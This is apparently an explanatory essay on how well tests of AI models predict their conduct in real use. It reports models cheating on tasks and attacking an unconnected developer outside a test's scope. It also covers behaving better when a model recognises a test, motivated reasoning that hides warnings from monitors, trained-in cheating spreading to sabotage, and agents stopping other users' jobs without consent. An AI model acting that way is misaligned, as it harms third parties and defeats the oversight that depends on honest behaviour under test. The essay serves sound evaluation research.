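Capability is a poor predictor of which of the top models cheats more. Astra and Fable are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, yet Fable cheated about five times as often. Fable did better on Epoch AI's own office tasks and Astra did better on GDPx, so the model that cheated more was stronger on one test and weaker on the other. Over the wider range of models, stronger ones may well cheat less. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is from an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Neon and from Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. But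 the two also differ in their training, and five models are too few to separate the effect of training from that of capability.

An average over scenarios can also hide how much a model's conduct varies between them. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats in one run in 25 whatever the scenario, or that it always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports something close to the second pattern on a different set of tests. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments, and two environments accounted for most of its average cheating rate of about 10%. A company whose work resembles one of those two should expect far more cheating than the average suggests.

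### Self-descriptions and stated values

Asking a model about itself takes much less effort than observing its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers predict what it does. They gave 12 post-trained models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, and then tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task used a card game to measure risk-taking. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to conform after a user disagreed.

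Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly above chance.

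This method may make self-reports look worse than they are. The researchers fitted the links between self-reports and behaviour separately for each model, across repeated runs with different prompts and settings. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation to predict its behaviour from. The same problem arose with the six models whose MMLU scores were almost equal. A model's self-reports could also be linked to its behaviour in a stable way that differs from the human one.

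A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers told the models to adopt an agreeable personality and checked whether this showed in the questionnaires and in the conformity task. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the instruction by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in conformity multiplied them by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero), and by no more than about 1.4 under any of the instruction's three wordings. An instruction can therefore greatly change how a model describes itself while barely changing its behaviour. The study included no reasoning models, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

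In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values models state with the actions they choose. They tested 56 values from a standard psychological theory in settings that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. A model first stated whether it agreed with a value in a given setting. Separately, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers scored the match with F1, which is 1 when the two answers always agree and gives no credit for agreement on the more common answer. The scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini.

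GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15%, though its score of 0.564 might suggest almost half. The model agreed with most values, and F1 seems to have counted only how well it matched on the ones it rejected. If so, its choices contradicted between a third and a half of its rejections, but only around a tenth of its agreements. Its stated values were therefore a fairly good guide to its choices when it agreed with a value, but a poor one in the rarer cases when it rejected one. The "action" was also a multiple-choice answer, so the study measured whether two kinds of answer agree. That is an easier standard than whether a model acts on its answers in the middle of a long task.

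Models are also unreliable when asked about something they have just done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope of a task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cheating may have missed some.

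### An attack that the model itself called harmful

The most detailed comparison of a model's answers with its actions followed an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software developer unconnected to the test, while stating in its reasoning that the developer was part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

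If Mythos 5 had been mistaken about the developer, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. They condensed the record of the run just before the attack into a summary, as agents do to keep track of long tasks, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue the task from each version for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

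After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary had much more effect than the evidence did, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

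One explanation is that the question and the task test different things. Asking "Would this harm a real person?" already points out that harm is possible, so a correct answer shows only that the model is capable of judging it. During the task, the model must raise the question itself and then let the answer override its goal. The models that attacked explicitly reasoned about harm in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model. In the rest, their reasoning never included the knowledge they had shown when questioned.

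When Mythos 5 did consider the matter, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they lacked the training details and experimental data needed for a confident explanation. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it finds a justification instead of a warning.

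Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap. The wording of an interview can therefore affect how reassuring a model's answers look.

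### Two models that never attacked

AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each had a clearly stated target and an opportunity to attack someone else. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted that attack, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for stopping |
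|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. That would fit the results for its successors, whose rates rose to 7% and then 32%. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, which is more encouraging, provided it would reach the same judgement outside a test.

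Attacks increased with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models, but decreased with capability among Anthropic's later releases. In Gray Swan's scenarios, the strongest models cheated least. No general rule about capability and conduct fits all these results. Anyone forecasting a new model's conduct from its capability score would need to know how its developer had trained it, and would still need to test the conduct itself.

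### When the model recognises the test

The newer Anthropic models may also have got good results because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs. The later models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently say whether the later models have better inclinations or are better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt applies to the misalignment scores Kaplan published.

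Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it believes it is in an alignment test and $m_0$ when it does not. If it holds that belief in a fraction $a$ of test runs and a fraction $b$ of real uses, its rates of misconduct are

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{use}} = b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0$$

With $m_1$ at 1%, $m_0$ at 20% and $a$ at 0.8, the test finds misconduct in 4.8% of runs. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, with $b$ at 0.05, it misbehaves in 19% of those uses. A successor that recognises 95% of the tests but is otherwise identical would score about 2%, so measured misconduct would fall by more than half with no change in real use. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are equal, recognition doesn't distort the result, so the rate at which a model recognises tests isn't enough to show how misleading its test results are.

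Models are recognising tests more often. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), written for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task was a honeypot, a situation built to tempt them. *Do models know when they are being evaluated* (2025) had already listed more superficial clues, such as the word "testbed" or an unusually formal user.

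A model's ability to tell alignment tests from capability tests matters more than its ability to recognise tests in general. A model can't fake a correct proof, so success on a capability test is evidence of the capability whether or not the model knew it was being tested, though it could fail on purpose. But a model can easily behave well for as long as an alignment test lasts. If it can identify the alignment tests, it could behave well in those and work normally in all the others, and its capability scores would not reveal this.

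Measuring how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its conduct requires changing that belief while keeping the temptation the same. peralice did this in one honeypot by adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 might also cheat at a different rate than 34% in real use, because it may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that METR had used a similar method on GPT-5. When METR added a label to a task marking it as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, GPT-5 refused more often and rarely mentioned the label in its final output.

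Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to change whether it believes it is being tested. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct on some of Anthropic's alignment tests. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented being tested, the misconduct rate rose to about 8%. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, which is the difference between $m_1$ and $m_0$ that a reader needs.

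More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but results so far are mixed. In one project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, better materials helped simulated audits win 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. The models may not have been acting on clues that they were being tested, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) placed honeypots in the code that Google's alignment researchers use. Gemini models rarely suspected a test, and they did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. This is better evidence of good conduct than a clean result in an obviously artificial setting, at least for coding work of that type.

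Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in a simulation that it would otherwise avoid. Mythos 5 attacked while stating that its target was simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. AISI still recommends treating misconduct in such tests as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also claimed that a real person was simulated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for misconduct. Records of ordinary use avoid artificial settings, but they cover only the opportunities for misconduct that happened to arise.

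### When a narrow fault spreads

Although good results in one setting have so far been weak evidence about another, bad results sometimes carry over much further than anyone expected. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

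When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but showed no such broad effect, so the code alone was not the cause. The effect apparently came from something the first set of examples implied about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm the person it was helping.

Later work suggested that the effect was not limited to code or to one model. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They found rates of up to 40%, and saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The same year, researchers at OpenAI traced it largely to an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.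 Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, and reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

Most of these experiments trained a fault into a model on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary development in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks that could be cheated. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code meant to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it cheated just as much, but the broader misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

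A high rate of cheating can therefore be part of a broad problem or one mostly limited to cheating, and we can't tell which from a figure such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%. A high rate is still a good reason to look for other misconduct, because learning to cheat in training is one known cause of broader misconduct.

### Telling a local fault from a broad one

The insecure-code experiments suggest a way to test whether a fault has spread. An evaluator who can train models should compare the faulty model with a control given the same training without the fault, or with the fault placed in a context that makes it legitimate. The evaluator should then test both models in unrelated situations chosen in advance. If only the faulty model misbehaves, the fault has spread. If neither does, the fault is probably local, although a small test could miss rare misconduct.

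The new situations have to differ in form as well as in subject. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions with the phrase and to fewer than one in 1,000 without it. Tests without the phrase would have made the model look safe, however many subjects they covered. Checking for internal features like the one OpenAI found might expose such a model without the phrase, but only if the feature is active while the model is behaving well.

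An outside evaluator usually can't train a control model, but can vary one thing at a time. If a model cheats in two environments out of 25, the evaluator can build new versions of those two, some that keep the temptation but change the subject and others that keep the subject but remove the temptation. If the model still cheats on new subjects when the temptation is present, that points to a general inclination, whereas cheating that stops when the subject or file format changes points to a habit learned from particular training tasks. Running each version with and without a sign that it is a test would show whether the model's recognition of the test accounts for the difference.

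The evidence about Mythos 5 goes beyond one incident, since the model attempted an attack in 60% of runs across 100 scenarios. But every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge in which the model had already tried and failed to reach its target, and AISI offers no evidence about other kinds of work. To test more directly how far the trait extends, evaluators could give the model a long accounting or research task, let it get stuck, and make the easiest way forward one that harms somebody outside the task.

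## From a sample of tests to use at scale and in groups

Claude Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in UK AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, but people may give a popular model millions of tasks. Finding no failures in a sample limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, without showing that it is zero. The limit also applies only to what the evaluators tested, one agent working alone. Companies now run agents in teams, and agents that serve different people share calendars, budgets and code.

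### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each use, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A failure rate is hard to believe if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about

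$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in their own patients.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The model may be much better than that, because $3/n$ is an upper limit, not an estimate. But a developer would need three million such trials to show with the same confidence that the model fails at most once in a million uses. If each of AISI's scenarios counts as one trial, the limit for Opus 5.5 is 3%.

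### Why real use can be worse

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real uses, but users phrase requests in ways that no tester thought of. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Trials also differ from real use if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

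Asking once also reveals little about what happens when many people ask the same thing. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they looked only at its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. All five models in the study were small, so current leading models may have very different rates.

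The trials also have to be independent. A test of 1,000 questions may consist of 50 types with 20 variations of each. If a model gets either every variation of a type right or every one wrong, the test amounts to 50 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after no observed failures is 6% instead of 0.3%.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same model to manage appointments, and a software update introduces a date format that the model misreads. Testing before the update would not reveal the problem, and all 1,000 clinics would have it on the same morning. A thousand human receptionists would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

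Adding a second model as a checker helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If the second misses 80% of the faults that got past the first, 8% get past both. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote.

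*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging $k$ equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation $\rho$ is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors agree more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve.

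### Forecasting from near misses

A developer who cannot run millions of trials can learn more from each one by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements to forecast the worst case among far more queries than they tested:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
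2. For each query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often tiny, so the model would pass an ordinary test.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
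5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. Convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of the $n$ queries.

The straight line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half, so that each tenfold increase replaces the probability with its square root. If the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the forecast is 3% for the worst in 10,000, 18% for the worst in 100,000 and 42% for the worst in a million. Someone who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

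Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 with queries about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands.

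Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of success. The study extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

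### How the forecasts have held up

The method depends on two assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states. The scores must keep following the straight line far beyond the sample, and the sample must include the types of query that cause the worst failures. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but it cannot reveal a type of query that is missing from the sample. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous type, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will contain about 100.

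Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, scoring the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. Forecasts from a sample of 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models. The true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, at the number of uses where that model's forecast was furthest off. Jones and colleagues used much larger samples, so these factors probably overstate the error of a careful forecast.

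Larger samples do not necessarily remove the error. For one small model and a closely related score, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as were sampled were too low on average from a sample of 1,000, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. A fixed safety margin would not correct these errors. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, but they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

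A good fit to the sample is not enough to justify the extrapolation. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer in two versions of a model. With 2,000 prompts, the difference was large and the fitted curves passed a standard test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 30 times smaller.

The most favourable later result comes from Angell and colleagues, who estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a specific harmful sentence. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the change by weighting the answers, so an answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to give counts for a hundredth as much. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating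 the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already found that another form of importance sampling beat extrapolation on small models.

Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But the predicted group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and they split the rewordings at random, so both groups mostly contained versions of the same requests. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for the estimates than for extrapolating from them to a much larger set of requests.

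A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release or add safeguards, but a low one is reassuring only about the types of query in the sample. A developer should therefore draw the sample from records of real use and search separately for unusual inputs.

### When sensible choices add up badly

Even a perfect forecast for one agent may not apply to a group. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record showing that it was working again. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

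$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

Each group could complete eight jobs. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew A could recover and saw the record, all nine agents chose A, so the group completed six jobs and left B idle. Each agent used correct evidence sensibly, but the group lost two jobs because all nine used it in the same way.

How often each agent chooses A does not determine the result either. Suppose every agent chooses A 78% of the time. They complete 7.4 jobs on average if they choose independently, but only 5.1 if they always match each other. Testing one agent at a time could not distinguish these groups. Ezaki and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave agents numbers without saying what to do with them. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all had the same one, although the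 overall share choosing each server barely changed.

The fallacy of composition is the assumption that a whole must have the properties of its parts. With AI agents, this assumption can be wrong about safety as well as efficiency. In April 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen, Daniel Zhu and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that groups of agents could act in misaligned ways even though each agent had gone through alignment training.

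### Nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why by comparing one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

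With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one team task would have predicted its result on the other.

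Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to leave it alone because it was outside their part of the work.

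Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap. However, the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

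The results of the remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured what happened:

- **Reviews and group chat** did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- **A safety lead**, one coder with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, helped considerably with most models on the sepsis task.
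- **A safety document**, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, helped modestly. It seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.
- **The lead and the document together** brought teams back to the single agents' level on the sepsis task. On the news task they came within a few points of it for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

A similar pair of remedies worked best when Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may need different remedies.

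### Agents with different users

In those teams, all the agents had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same resource. It compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams of one agent per user, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

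| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running researchers' jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a release | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

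In the fourth setting, which covered group meals and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams achieved only 7% of the possible value from the research budget. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing the research budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents making group bookings did act, but often too soon. In at least 94% of cases, the request had been sent to the agent that completed the booking, but that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

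Which remedy worked also depended on the task. Budget-sharing teams of four or eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead instructed to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. For bookings, letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 47.4% succeeded with a lead. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above that of the ordinary coordinator.

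A coordinator is not always an option, because people who share a calendar may not want the same agent acting for all of them. The scores also measure the group's outcome, so some agents may have served their own users well even when the score is low. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores. A group test therefore has to record how the agents treated each user as well as the group score.

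### What carries over from one agent to a group

Some properties of a group follow from tests of its members. If each agent works on a separate task, with its own resources and without exchanging messages, the group's output is the sum of what the agents produce alone. If working in a group does not change the failure rate, the expected number of failures is that rate times the number of uses, even when failures are correlated, but the chance that many agents fail at once depends on the correlation. A limit on access applies to the group if it binds every agent and none of them can lift it. For example, if no agent has or can gain access to a payment system, the group cannot make payments through it.

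Refusals are a less reliable guide. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people combined two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone.

Once agents divide a task, exchange messages or compete for something, evaluators need to test the group itself, with the number of agents, permissions and mix of models it will have in use. They should check whether any agent tests the finished product, whether warnings arrive before an irreversible step, and what happens when there is too little of a resource for all the agents. They also need to vary the group's size, since a lead that was enough for eight agents was not enough for sixteen.

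The rule of three applies to these tests too, but each run of a group counts as one trial, however many agents the group contains. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each team about 30 times. If all 30 runs of a team were clean, its failure rate could still be about 10%. Running each of 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so 1,000 runs would take roughly 46 billion. Even if all 1,000 were clean, the failure rate could still be about three in 1,000.
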